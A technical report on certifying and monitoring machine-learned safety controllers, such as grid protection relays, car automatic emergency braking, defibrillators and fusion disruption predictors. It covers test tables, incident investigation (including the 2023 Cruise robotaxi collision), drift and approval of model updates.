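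Carmakers have resisted the standard through their trade association, which petitioned NHTSA in 2024 and went to court in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court has put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule.

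NHTSA bases the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected braking, which suggests that it still lacks the evidence to set a limit on spurious trips per kilometre, more than two years after it issued the standard.

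ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers how the model is developed, which the track tests don't examine. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as the failure of Uber's test car to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a carmaker derives safety requirements for the model, controls the data and training, and assembles the evidence into an assurance argument. The specification sets no general limit on missed or spurious braking. US law doesn't require carmakers to follow it, and a car could pass every FMVSS 127 test even if the model's developers kept no training records.

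### Defibrillators

Medical regulators allowed defibrillators that determine automatically whether to shock long before anyone proposed using deep neural networks for this. Public defibrillators, found on the walls of stations and offices, have to work for untrained bystanders who can't read a heart trace. In the United States, the FDA must approve each defibrillator model before sale.

The American Heart Association set performance goals for an automatic defibrillator's decision whether to shock in *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation*, a 1997 statement by Kerber, Becker and colleagues. The goals apply to heart-rhythm recordings free of interference.

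| Heart rhythm | Right decision | Minimum recordings | Goal for correct decisions | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 200 | Over 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | Over 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% | 97% |
| Other organised rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | 30 | Over 95% | 88% |
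| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | 100 | Over 95% | 92% |
| Fine ventricular fibrillation and other ventricular tachycardia | Uncertain | 25 of each | Report only | None |

The goals are for sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms that the device shocks, and specificity, the share of other rhythms that it correctly leaves alone. The last column gives a one-sided 90% confidence limit, so a device that shocks only 87% of patients with coarse fibrillation would still reach the 90% goal in about one test in ten.

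The goal for coarse fibrillation is lenient by industrial standards, since it allows one missed demand in ten, which is at the edge of SIL 1. This is tolerable because a patient with no defibrillator would probably die, so a device that works nine times in ten saves many lives. A missed shock also leaves time for another analysis or for a person to intervene. Shocking a healthy heart does harm that the patient would otherwise have escaped, so the goal for normal rhythm is ten times stricter.

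The Jewel's classifier exceeded the goals for coarse fibrillation and normal rhythm when tested on recordings, but such a test can't show that a wearable defibrillator is safe. A public defibrillator is normally used only on people who have collapsed, while a wearable one monitors a mostly healthy rhythm day and night. If it made a decision every ten seconds and wrongly called for a shock 1% of the time, that would be about 86 false calls a day. FDA therefore also had a live trial with a limit on inappropriate shocks per patient-month. Designers of any controller that runs continuously need evidence from both recordings and live trials.

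### A table for other sectors

Much of the defibrillator table would transfer to other sectors. It separates missed shocks from unnecessary ones, gives each kind of event its own goal and fixes the number of tests in advance. It applies equally to a random forest and a fixed rule. It also includes rhythms on which experts disagree about the right decision. Developers must report their results on these rhythms, but the table doesn't set a correct answer for them.

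The table below shows one possible version for the hypothetical transformer. It keeps the classifier's target of one missed fault in 2,000 and divides the allowance of 0.05 spurious trips a year equally between two harmless events. The number of faults on neighbouring equipment is an assumption.

| Event | Right decision | Frequency | Permitted errors | Tests without an error, at 95% confidence |
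|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault inside the transformer | Trip | Once in 10 years | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| Fault on neighbouring equipment | No trip | 20 a year | 0.125% | 2,396 |
| Energising the transformer | No trip | 4 a year | 0.625% | 478 |
| Minor internal fault that may not worsen | Uncertain | Unknown | Report only | None |

The totals are far larger than for defibrillators because the transformer's targets are stricter. Two hundred tests without an error would only support a claim that the miss rate is below 1.5%. A simulator could produce several thousand faults, but collecting recordings of that many real faults would require many utilities to share confidential data.

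Differences between plants are a more serious problem. Human hearts are similar enough that one set of recordings can represent most patients, though perhaps not children, but two substations can differ in voltage, wiring, sensors and nearby generators. A national table could therefore specify the kinds of event and how to count them, while each owner supplied how often each kind occurs. A fixed test set would also lose its value once developers began tuning their models to it, so an independent laboratory would have to keep the test events secret and replace them from time to time.

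### Relay type tests

Regulators seldom approve individual relay models for power grids. A utility generally chooses its own, relying heavily on type tests, in which a laboratory examines a sample and the result applies to every unit of the same design. The main standards are the IEC 60255 series. KEMA Labs' *Protection relays*, a testing company's account of its services, lists two broad groups of tests. One covers the hardware, including its resistance to heat, shock and electrical interference, and the other covers functions such as overcurrent, distance and differential protection.

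The hardware tests apply to a learned relay without change, because interference and heat affect its electronics in the same way. The functional tests assume that an engineer has written down what the relay should do. In the overcurrent part of the series, for instance, one standard curve gives the time to trip as

t = TMS × 0.14 / [(I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1]

Here I is the current, Iₛ the setting and TMS a multiplier that the utility chooses. With a multiplier of 1, the relay should trip in 10.0 seconds at twice the setting and 3.0 seconds at ten times the setting. If a sample relay matches the curve at a dozen currents, the laboratory can reasonably infer that it also matches at the currents in between, because the formula is smooth and the designers programmed it directly.

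A trained classifier has no such curve, so one that trips correctly at 10 and 30 ohms of fault resistance may not do so at 20. A laboratory could still run the distance tests on a learned distance relay and record whether it trips. KEMA Labs offers suitable hardware-in-the-loop tests on a real-time simulator. A pass would cover the tested faults and give only weak assurance about others.

Type tests also rely on settings being separate from the design. A utility can install the same overcurrent relay at 500 sites with 500 different settings, and the certificate covers all of them because the formula is the same. If a developer retrains a classifier for each site, each version is in effect a new design. Installing one model everywhere avoids that problem but may cause far more false trips at some sites, as the cross-relay study by Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues suggests. A certificate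 for a learned relay should therefore name the exact model file and the sites or conditions it covers.

In a 2026 paper for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, Vogt and colleagues propose a process to fill part of the gap. They identify shortcomings in the technical and regulatory frameworks as barriers to using AI in critical infrastructure. Their process has a stage for specifying requirements, followed by the offline development and supervised online operation mentioned earlier. The system must meet set criteria to move from one stage to the next. The process has a fair chance of influencing practice because the authors include staff of Siemens and Hitachi Energy, which make relays, and of a German network company.

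Even the last of these three stages is supervised, which suits the example system because an engineer has time to review a relay setting before it takes effect. A classifier that opens a breaker within 40 ms would need a fourth stage, with its own criteria for disconnecting the supervisor. These might include a minimum period of shadow operation and a count of harmless disturbances that the classifier correctly ignored.

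### Numbers, processes and arguments

| Sector | Who approves | What the approver mainly relies on | Whether a learned model may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA | A documented process linked to a safety assessment | Draft guidance only |
| Nuclear power | National regulator | Design rules and a reasoned safety case | No known approval for a power reactor |
| Cars, US | The maker certifies, and NHTSA can check | Track tests with fixed pass marks | Yes, if the car passes |
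| Defibrillators, US | FDA | Error rates on recordings and a clinical trial | Yes, the Jewel does |
| Power grids | Usually the utility | Type tests of a defined function | No rule specific to learned trips |

Numerical performance requirements are practical where testers can cheaply reproduce the situations a device must respond to and most devices face similar situations, as with heart rhythms and stationary cars. They let an outsider check a trained model without understanding how it works, which may explain why learned models already act without human review in medicine and vehicles. Meeting the requirements doesn't show how a model will respond to something the test leaves out, such as the shadow of an overpass.

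Aviation regulators rely on checking the development process because the failures they fear most are too rare to measure. But a developer can follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a poor classifier, so the process should end with measuring the classifier's error rate. Nuclear regulators judge a safety argument because reactors differ and a single failure can have very serious consequences. That approach can accommodate almost any technology, but it depends on assessors who know enough about machine learning to find flaws in a well-written argument.

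A utility that owns a learned grid relay has no complete certification regime to follow, but it could combine parts of those in other fields. A table of events modelled on the defibrillator goals would set the number of tests, and EASA's second verification would show that the installed model is the one that was tested. The main weakness is that the utility both wants the relay and decides whether it is safe enough, which independent checks like those in British nuclear practice would address.

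## Investigating a wrong or missed trip

Even a certified controller will sometimes miss a hazard or trip without one, because its failure targets allow some errors. An investigator has to find out whether a particular error was one of those expected errors or a sign of a more serious problem, such as a broken sensor or a kind of fault the model never learned to recognise. Attributing the event to chance is rarely enough, because a frozen classifier will repeat the mistake when given the same input.

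### Preserving the evidence

Before a reset, a restart or a software update, staff should save the following records:

| Record | How the investigator uses it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor samples from before and after the event | To check whether a hazard existed and to replay the decision |
| The model file and preprocessing software, with checksums | To confirm which versions were running |
| The threshold and trip-logic settings | To recalculate the decision from the scores |
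| Every score, including those below the threshold | To compare the replay with the original |
| Outputs of monitors, input checks and inhibits | To see whether anything blocked or forced the trip |
| Times of the trip command and the actuator's response | To separate a late decision from a slow breaker |

The clocks that timestamp these records must differ by much less than the interval between decisions. If two recorders' clocks differ by 5 ms and the controller makes a decision every 2.5 ms, nobody can tell which decision came before a change in the signals.

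Continuous recording captures missed trips as well as actual ones and requires a modest amount of storage. Recording 48 signals, each at 6,400 samples a second and four bytes per sample, takes about 106 gigabytes a day. The owner can keep several days of data, overwrite the oldest, and copy the relevant part when someone reports damage.

### Replaying the decision

The investigator next feeds the raw samples into the exact model, software and settings that were in service, preferably on the same hardware, and compares the new scores with the recorded ones. The replay should begin well before the event, because filters and rules such as "three detections in a row" depend on earlier samples. Every score should match, because two versions of a model may both trip on a severe fault but differ on milder ones.

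Tiny differences between the replayed score and the original can come from rounding and matter only if the score was very close to the threshold. Larger differences suggest that the controller and the recorder received different data, perhaps because the network dropped a message, or that the controller was running different software from the replay. The investigator has to resolve the mismatch first, because a replay that doesn't reproduce the decision can't explain it.

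Investigators can also replay the same samples through the developer's original version of the model. If the original decides correctly and the installed version doesn't, the developers probably introduced the fault when they adapted the model to the hardware.

### Locating the fault

A successful replay shows that the controller decided as it normally would on those inputs, but the inputs may have been wrong. The investigator therefore follows the signal from the sensor to the actuator.

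| Finding | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| An independent instrument disagrees with the raw samples | Sensor or wiring |
| The raw samples are right, but the values that reach the model are wrong | Preprocessing |
| The model receives the right values, and no acceptable threshold would give the right decision | Model |
| The model receives the right values, and another acceptable threshold would give the right decision | Threshold |
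| The trip command is right, but the breaker opens late or not at all | Actuator |
| Every part meets its requirements, and the decision is still wrong | Specification |

A threshold is "acceptable" here if it meets the targets for both missed and spurious trips on the full test set. Without that condition, an investigator could blame the threshold for almost any error, since some other threshold would always have reversed the decision.

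Specification faults are easy to overlook because every component passes its own test. In the Tempe crash, for instance, the software suppressed braking for one second, as its designers intended.

Several faults may also combine. The investigator can correct each one alone in the replay and note which corrections would have changed the outcome.

### Testing the suspected cause

Attribution methods can suggest which signals to examine, but the investigator has to change those signals and run the controller again. In a good test, removing the suspected cause from the recording reverses the decision, and adding it to recordings of similar events that the controller handled correctly produces the same error in at least some of them.

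The investigator then searches the archive for similar events. For a wrong trip, these include both past trips and near misses, in which the same cause raised the score but not above the threshold. For a missed trip, the investigator looks for real hazards that the controller only narrowly caught.

The repair should cover the whole class of failure. Suppose a controller wrongly trips when operators energise a transformer at an unlucky moment in the voltage cycle. Adding a recording of that event to the training data may teach the model to recognise only that recording. Developers should simulate many variations of the event, then train on some of them and test on the rest. If a faulty sensor or wrong setting caused the failure, retraining may be the wrong remedy.

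### What would have happened without the trip

These steps assume that the investigator knows the decision was wrong. A missed trip often leaves damage, but after a trip, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A gas injection that saves a tokamak from a disruption and one that ends a healthy discharge may leave similar records.

Physical inspection helps less as the controller gets faster. At the hypothetical transformer's target rates, two-thirds of trips are responses to real faults. Suppose an inspection finds damage after 95% of real faults and never after a spurious trip. If it finds none, the chance that the fault was real falls from 67% to 9%. If a faster controller interrupted faults so early that only half left visible damage, finding none would lower that chance only to 50%.

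Independent sensors that keep recording after the trip can provide some of the missing evidence, and engineers can simulate how the plant would have continued from its last recorded state. Shadow operation avoids the problem because the classifier's alarms don't affect the plant. Where a missed trip would do little harm, as in a low-current tokamak discharge, the owner could also withhold some trips.

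People can disagree about what counts as a false alarm even when the outcome is known. In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET*, Bürli, Pau and colleagues (2024) tested two disruption predictors on recorded plasma discharges and first counted an alarm as false if the discharge didn't disrupt. Many of these false alarms came within 200 ms of an instability that experts had labelled, such as a build-up of impurities, so they recounted those alarms as correct.

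| Network | False-alarm rate, original count | False-alarm rate, after the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Single moments | 55.7% | 28.8% |
| Recent history | 23.3% | 8.2% |

The networks' outputs were the same in both counts. The lower rates are relevant if an alarm prompts a gentle correction, such as a change in heating. The higher rates are more relevant if an alarm ends the discharge, because these discharges ended without a disruption even though the networks took no action. But JET's ordinary control system may have corrected some of the instabilities, in which case a few of those alarms warned of a real danger.

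Some alarms may also have fallen near an instability by chance. If instabilities occurred at random about once every two seconds, 18% of randomly timed alarms would fall within 200 ms of one. Bürli and colleagues do not compare their alarms with random ones. Each of their five test sets had only about 43 discharges, so the fall from 23.3% to 8.2% comes from two or three discharges per set. An owner should define a spurious trip before examining any events and report every later change to the definition alongside the original count.

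### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with much of the technical detail redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines into one sequence.

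| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | – | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
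| −0.25 | 19.1 | It commands braking and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | It hits her and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | – | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | – | It detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop and stay there or, if it classified the collision as less severe, pull over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software calculated from its latest track of the object. Just before contact, the laser sensors that supplied the track had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg. The track put her beside the car when she was in front of it, so the software selected the pullover.

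The car was in the outermost lane and could have ended its pull-over immediately, but its map had a mislabelled lane edge. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

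The dragging ended early because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The car stopped for the wrong reason, since the software never recognised that someone was underneath, but an investigator who looked only at outcomes might have counted the stop as a success.

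Exponent's report makes clear that one part of the system was learned, but leaves others uncertain.

| Function | Was it learned? | Part in the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the paths of people and vehicles | Yes, by deep learning | Predicted that the pedestrian would clear the robotaxi's lane in time |
| Detecting and tracking objects | Probably in part, but the details are redacted | Lost track of her after the Nissan hit her |
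| Detecting and locating a collision | Described as a "dynamic threshold" on several data streams | Classified the collision as a side impact |
| Choosing the protective action | Apparently by fixed rules | Chose to pull over |
| Checking wheel speeds | Apparently by fixed rules | Ended the dragging |

The public evidence therefore doesn't show that a trained classifier chose the wrong action. More likely, a conventional rule acted on a bad track, which may have come from a learned component. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision, so checking each part for defects would not have explained it.

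The learned prediction may have contributed to the first impact. Koopman points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to respond when she came back into the lane. Exponent concludes that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that.

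Cruise also handled the evidence badly. The first two videos to reach its staff lasted 3 and 14 seconds and did not show the dragging. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready by 2:14 the next morning, but no employee received a notification for more than four hours. Koopman found no mention of a methodical procedure for preserving the car's configuration and communication logs, beyond downloading its data.

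More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to play the full video, often over a poor connection, but did not bring up the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead officials, but it interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors.

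Cruise did search for the wider class of failure, in a three-week review of past driving and simulations described in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The company then estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would have been about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but only 5% at one per 100 million. A single collision can't establish the rate, but it makes one per 100 million miles look doubtful.

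The recall covered 950 systems. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The recall report doesn't mention the map, so it doesn't show whether anyone looked for other mislabelled lane edges. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency reviewed 2,759 reports, which included five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury. The agency closed its investigation because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. Its summary mentions no independent test of the new software.

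### Whether PRC-004 would catch a model defect

North American grid owners must investigate relay errors. Under NERC's *PRC-004-6*, the owner of a breaker on the high-voltage grid has 120 days after certain breaker operations to determine whether its protection equipment caused a misoperation. Misoperations fall into six categories: failure to trip, slow trip and unnecessary trip, each either during a fault or at another time. An unnecessary trip during a fault is a response to a fault on other equipment, according to NERC's *Standard PRC-004-3* (2014), a draft of an earlier version. Trips caused by on-site testing or commissioning don't count as misoperations.

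Owners in the United States report the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter, according to *Misoperation Information Data Analysis System (MIDAS)*, a page from the regional reliability body MRO. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes how ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, has other engineers review the reports and ask for corrections.

This process would probably detect a learned relay's spurious trips, because the breaker opens and the owner has to account for it. Once the owner finds a cause, the standard generally requires the owner to develop a corrective action plan and assess whether it applies to their other protection systems, which is useful when a model is installed at many sites. But the owner may close a case by declaring that they found no cause, which would be tempting if nobody could explain the network's decision.

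Other defects could escape the process entirely:

- Some hazards never cause a breaker to operate. If a classifier misses a high-impedance fault and no other relay detects it either, there may be no operation to review. Most local distribution lines, where fallen conductors are a particular concern, are outside the standard anyway.
- The standard judges all the protection on a piece of equipment together. If a classifier runs in parallel with a relay and misses a fault that the relay clears in time, no misoperation has occurred.
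- NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021) excludes operations that control systems initiate. An owner who classed a learned controller as a control system could leave its trips out of the reports.

The causes that owners report, such as incorrect settings and failed relays, also fit trained models badly. When a model misjudges a kind of fault it never encountered in training, there may be no wrong setting or broken part to report. Different owners might file the same defect under different causes, making the pattern hard for analysts to see. To find these defects, an owner should keep its own log of every disagreement between the classifier and the conventional relays, including those that caused no misoperation.

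### An invented incident

In this invented incident, a learned controller monitors a transformer on a 60 Hz grid and makes a decision every 2.5 ms. It compares the currents on the transformer's two sides, scaled so that they should be equal, and trips when three successive scores exceed 0.80. Lightning strikes a neighbouring line, and the controller disconnects the transformer. Investigators compare the controller's records with those of an independent fault recorder.

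| Time (ms) | Record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The independent recorder shows both currents rising from 400 to 4,000 amperes and staying equal | The fault is outside the transformer, so the controller should not trip |
| 1 | In the controller's record, the low-voltage current rises 1 ms after the high-voltage current | Something between the sensor and the model has delayed one signal |
| 10 | The score reaches 0.86 | The model has mistaken the delayed signal for an internal fault |
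| 12.5 | The score reaches 0.93 | The error is not a single bad decision |
| 15 | The score reaches 0.97, and the controller sends a trip command | The trip logic has followed its settings |
| 22 | The line's relay sends its own trip command | The line's protection has detected the fault independently |
| 58 | The transformer's breaker opens | The actuator has worked normally |
| 63 | The line's breaker opens and clears the fault | The line's protection didn't need the transformer to trip |

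At 60 Hz, a delay of 1 ms shifts a current's phase by 21.6 degrees. Two equal currents that are out of phase by that much appear to differ by 2 × sin(10.8°), or 37% of either current. In normal operation the false difference is 150 amperes, which is too small to trigger a trip. During the line fault it is 1,500 amperes, which looks like current flowing into a fault inside the transformer.

The replay reproduces all the recorded scores. When the investigators remove the delay, the highest score falls to 0.11. They then add the same delay to recordings of 40 earlier faults on neighbouring equipment, and the controller trips on 17 of them, compared with none without the delay. The delay therefore caused the trip.

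Maintenance records show that technicians had updated the software in the low-voltage measuring unit five weeks earlier, and the new version includes a filter that delays the unit's output by 1 ms. After the update, two smaller faults on neighbouring lines produced peak scores of 0.71 and 0.76, although no such fault had previously scored above 0.20. Nobody noticed the higher scores because neither fault caused a trip.

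Raising the threshold to 0.98, as a manager suggests, would have prevented this trip, but it would also miss 31 of the 5,990 simulated internal faults in the test set. That miss rate, 0.52%, is ten times the classifier's limit. The owner instead corrects the delay at every site that uses the new software. It also adds a check that the two currents agree during normal running, which would have revealed the 37% mismatch on the day of the update. The original specification set no limit on timing errors between the signals, so the engineers add one and test the controller up to that limit.

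## Monitoring in service and approving model changes

In the hypothetical incident, a software update in a measuring unit caused the spurious trip, although the model had not changed. An approval should therefore name everything the test results depend on, including the model file, the threshold, the sensors, the processor and the operating domain. A change to any of them means that some of the evidence no longer applies.

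| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor or sensor software | Timing and scaling of the inputs | Hardware-in-the-loop tests and checks between signals |
| New generators, lines or operating conditions | The operating domain and the mix of demands | Tests for the new conditions |
| New threshold | Both error rates and the delay | A recount from the stored scores |
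| New processor | Timing and rounding | Tests of the installed controller |
| Retrained model | Every result that depends on the weights | The whole test programme for the model |

### Shadow operation before connection

During shadow operation, the classifier should run on the hardware it will use in service. *Real-time disruption prediction in the plasma control system of HL-2A* describes live tests on a Chinese tokamak, first with the predictor disconnected from mitigation and then with it connected. *An interpretable, transferable and real-time disruption predictor in HL-2A* reports 89.0% accuracy in online tests and shows one discharge in which the predictor triggered a gas injection. An owner couldn't approve a controller on that accuracy figure, because it combines missed and spurious trips.

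The spurious-trip target sets a minimum length for the shadow period. A fleet of 100 of the hypothetical transformers could supply the necessary 60 transformer-years in about seven months, but that may leave out the lightning season or the winter peak, so a full year is safer. In 100 transformer-years, the fleet could have one spurious trip and still meet the target at 95% confidence, provided that the owner decided beforehand to allow one.

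The same year would provide little evidence about missed trips, because detecting all of the fleet's roughly ten internal faults would only support the claim that the miss rate is below 26%. The owner must therefore have good evidence about missed trips before the shadow period begins.

Owners can also connect the controller to a milder action before giving it the full trip. *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes two live uses of a predictor on HL-3, a larger Chinese tokamak. While the machine was working up to 1.6 million amperes, an alarm made the control system ramp the current down quickly. The team estimates that this reduced the current at disruption from about 1.4 to 0.9 million amperes in one discharge. In a later campaign, alarms triggered massive gas injection. The team chose the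 ramp-down to keep the machine's wall in good condition, but owners could use the same sequence to approve a controller in stages.

With gas injection connected, the predictor was right in 21 of 22 valid discharges. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 20%. The count also depends on judging what would have happened without the gas in the discharges it ended.

### What agreement with the existing relay shows

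Engineers often compare a classifier in shadow operation with the relay it will join or replace. The percentage of time they agree is almost meaningless, because a device that never tripped would agree 99.99999997% of the time with a relay that tripped for a tenth of a second once in ten years.

Agreement by event is more useful, but it only measures how closely the classifier matches the relay. If the relay misses 5% of faults, a classifier that always agrees with it will miss the same 5%. A classifier that caught every fault would disagree with the relay on those events, and an engineer who trusted the relay would count the extra detections as spurious trips.

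Somebody therefore has to use evidence that neither device uses, such as an inspection or a separate recorder, to investigate each disagreement. If both devices miss a fault, there is no disagreement to investigate, but reports of fallen conductors from line crews and customers can reveal some of these faults.

### What to measure in service

After connection, the owner needs measures that change before the controller makes a serious error.

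| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average, spread and correlation of the inputs | Failing sensors and new operating conditions | Changes that appear only during faults |
| Distribution of scores | A general change in the model's response | A rise in rare high scores |
| Peak score in each harmless disturbance | A shrinking margin to the threshold | Loss of dependability |
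| Spurious trips per year | An error rate above its target | Changes too small or recent to affect the count |
| Disagreements with the conventional relay | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors that both make |

Detectors of unfamiliar input judge one window at a time, whereas these measures compare whole periods. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts scores into ranges and compares the share aᵢ in each range during the approval tests with the share bᵢ in service:

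PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

An index of zero means that the shares are identical. The credit-scoring rule of thumb that treats anything below 0.1 as minor is unsafe here. If the share of scores above the threshold rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, this would add only about 0.0001 to the index, but at 400 decisions a second, false trip calls would rise from about 13 to 126,000 a year.

Peak scores are more informative than counts of spurious trips, because the target allows only one spurious trip in 20 years. The hypothetical transformer goes through about 24 harmless disturbances a year, counting energisations and faults on neighbouring equipment, and the peak score from each shows how far it stayed below the threshold. In the invented incident, the owner would have had warning before the trip if they had reviewed peak scores regularly.

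None of these measures counts missed trips. To check dependability, engineers can add simulated fault currents to recent recordings from the plant and run them through a copy of the controller. If the copy's scores on these faults fall from one quarter to the next, the plant's signals have changed in a way that makes faults harder to detect.

### Six spurious trips where two were expected

Suppose the approval allowed for two spurious trips a year, and the log shows six. If trips occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of six or more is

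1 − Σ e⁻² 2ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to 5

which is about 1.7%.

This doesn't mean there is a 98.3% chance that the controller has changed. If the auditor had thought there was a 5% chance that the rate had tripled, and otherwise expected it to be unchanged, six trips would raise that chance to 41%. The size of the fleet also matters, because among 100 controllers that all met the target of two trips a year, there is an 81% chance that at least one would have six or more.

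The result justifies an investigation but is not enough by itself to withdraw the approval. The auditor should check whether the six trips were separate events, since a single storm or loose wire could cause several. If the trips began after a change to the plant or the software, the auditor should examine that change first. Where a spurious trip could injure someone, the owner should restrict the controller immediately and rely on other protection. Otherwise, the controller can usually stay armed during the investigation. Nobody should raise the threshold just to reduce the count.

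A normal trip count doesn't prove that a controller is healthy either. If the true rate had tripled to six a year, there would still be a 45% chance of five or fewer trips in the first year. Action levels should follow each controller's own target. At the transformer's target of 0.05 spurious trips a year, the chance of at least one in a year is only 4.9%, and the chance of at least two is 0.12%.

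### Drift in fusion predictors

The JET tokamak ran a frozen model for a long period. Its disruption predictor, APODIS, was trained on discharges between 2006 and 2009, when the machine had a carbon wall, and kept running live without retraining after JET installed a metal wall. *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-Like Wall Campaigns* covers the first three campaigns with the new wall, and *Disruption Prediction on JET During the ILW Experimental Campaigns* (Moreno, Vega and colleagues, 2016) covers a later period. Both papers evaluate the alarms, not any action that followed them.

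| Period | Discharges | Disruptions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three campaigns with the metal wall | 991 | 98.36% | 0.92% |
| July 2013 to October 2014 | More than 1,449 | 85.38% | 2.46% |

The share of missed disruptions rose from 1.64% to 14.62%, although the exact increase is uncertain because the two evaluations may have counted disruptions differently. Still, the model did well just after the wall was replaced and much worse later, with the same wall. An owner who reviewed the model only after major hardware changes could have missed this decline.

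*CNN disruption predictor at JET* (Aymerich, Sias and colleagues, 2023) traces another predictor's decline to its single radiation camera, which had a horizontal view. The predictor used recorded data and didn't control the machine. In 2020, high-power experiments produced radiation near the outer edge of the plasma, and the predictor misclassified it as a dangerous build-up in the core. Aymerich and colleagues added a camera with a vertical view and split the model into two networks, either of which could raise the alarm.

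The new version raised one false alarm in 149 normal discharges, compared with 14 for the old one, and missed two of 108 disruptions instead of four. Both versions were trained on the same discharges from 2011 to 2013, so the improvement came from the new inputs and design. Retraining the old design might have achieved much less, because one camera could not show where the radiation came from.

A model's performance can fall as a new machine moves into higher operating ranges, as happened in tests with data from HL-3. Yang and colleagues trained models on discharges from the lower part of the machine's operating range and tested them on recordings from three higher ranges. When they divided the data by plasma current, for example, they trained below 520,000 amperes and tested at up to 1.7 million. The standard network's performance declined quickly. The performance of a modified version,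 which forecasts the plasma's behaviour and looks for departures from the forecast, declined more slowly.

Performance fell steadily as current or magnetic field moved away from the training range. With stored energy or plasma pressure, it stayed fairly stable up to a point and then dropped sharply. Monitoring can give useful warning of a steady decline, but a sharp drop may happen between two reviews. Where engineers suspect a sharp drop, they should enforce the limits of the operating domain in software and approve each extension of that domain separately.

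### Three policies for updates

Freezing the model makes monitoring easier to interpret, because any change in the scores must come from the plant, the sensors or the computer. But it can't prevent drift. If performance falls below the target, the owner has to narrow the operating domain, disconnect the controller or replace the model.

Periodic retraining with full re-approval lets the model keep up with changes in the plant, but it is slow. For the hypothetical transformer, each new version of the model would have to repeat every test in the event table, including 5,990 internal faults without a miss. The old model can stay connected while its replacement runs in shadow operation, so the plant stays protected.

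The third policy is to agree on permitted changes in advance. Since a change in the law in 2022, FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the approved procedure. FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria;
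- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A plan for the transformer might allow retraining on new fault recordings but not new inputs, a larger operating domain or looser targets. It should specify fresh test events, a period of shadow operation and a way to restore the old model.

A plan for approving model changes can let the miss rate rise gradually. If each update may miss 10% more faults than the previous version, seven updates can nearly double the miss rate. Each version should therefore meet the original targets, not just perform almost as well as the previous one. The plan should also limit how many models a developer can submit for testing. A model exactly at the permitted miss rate has a 5% chance of passing the 5,990 tests. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

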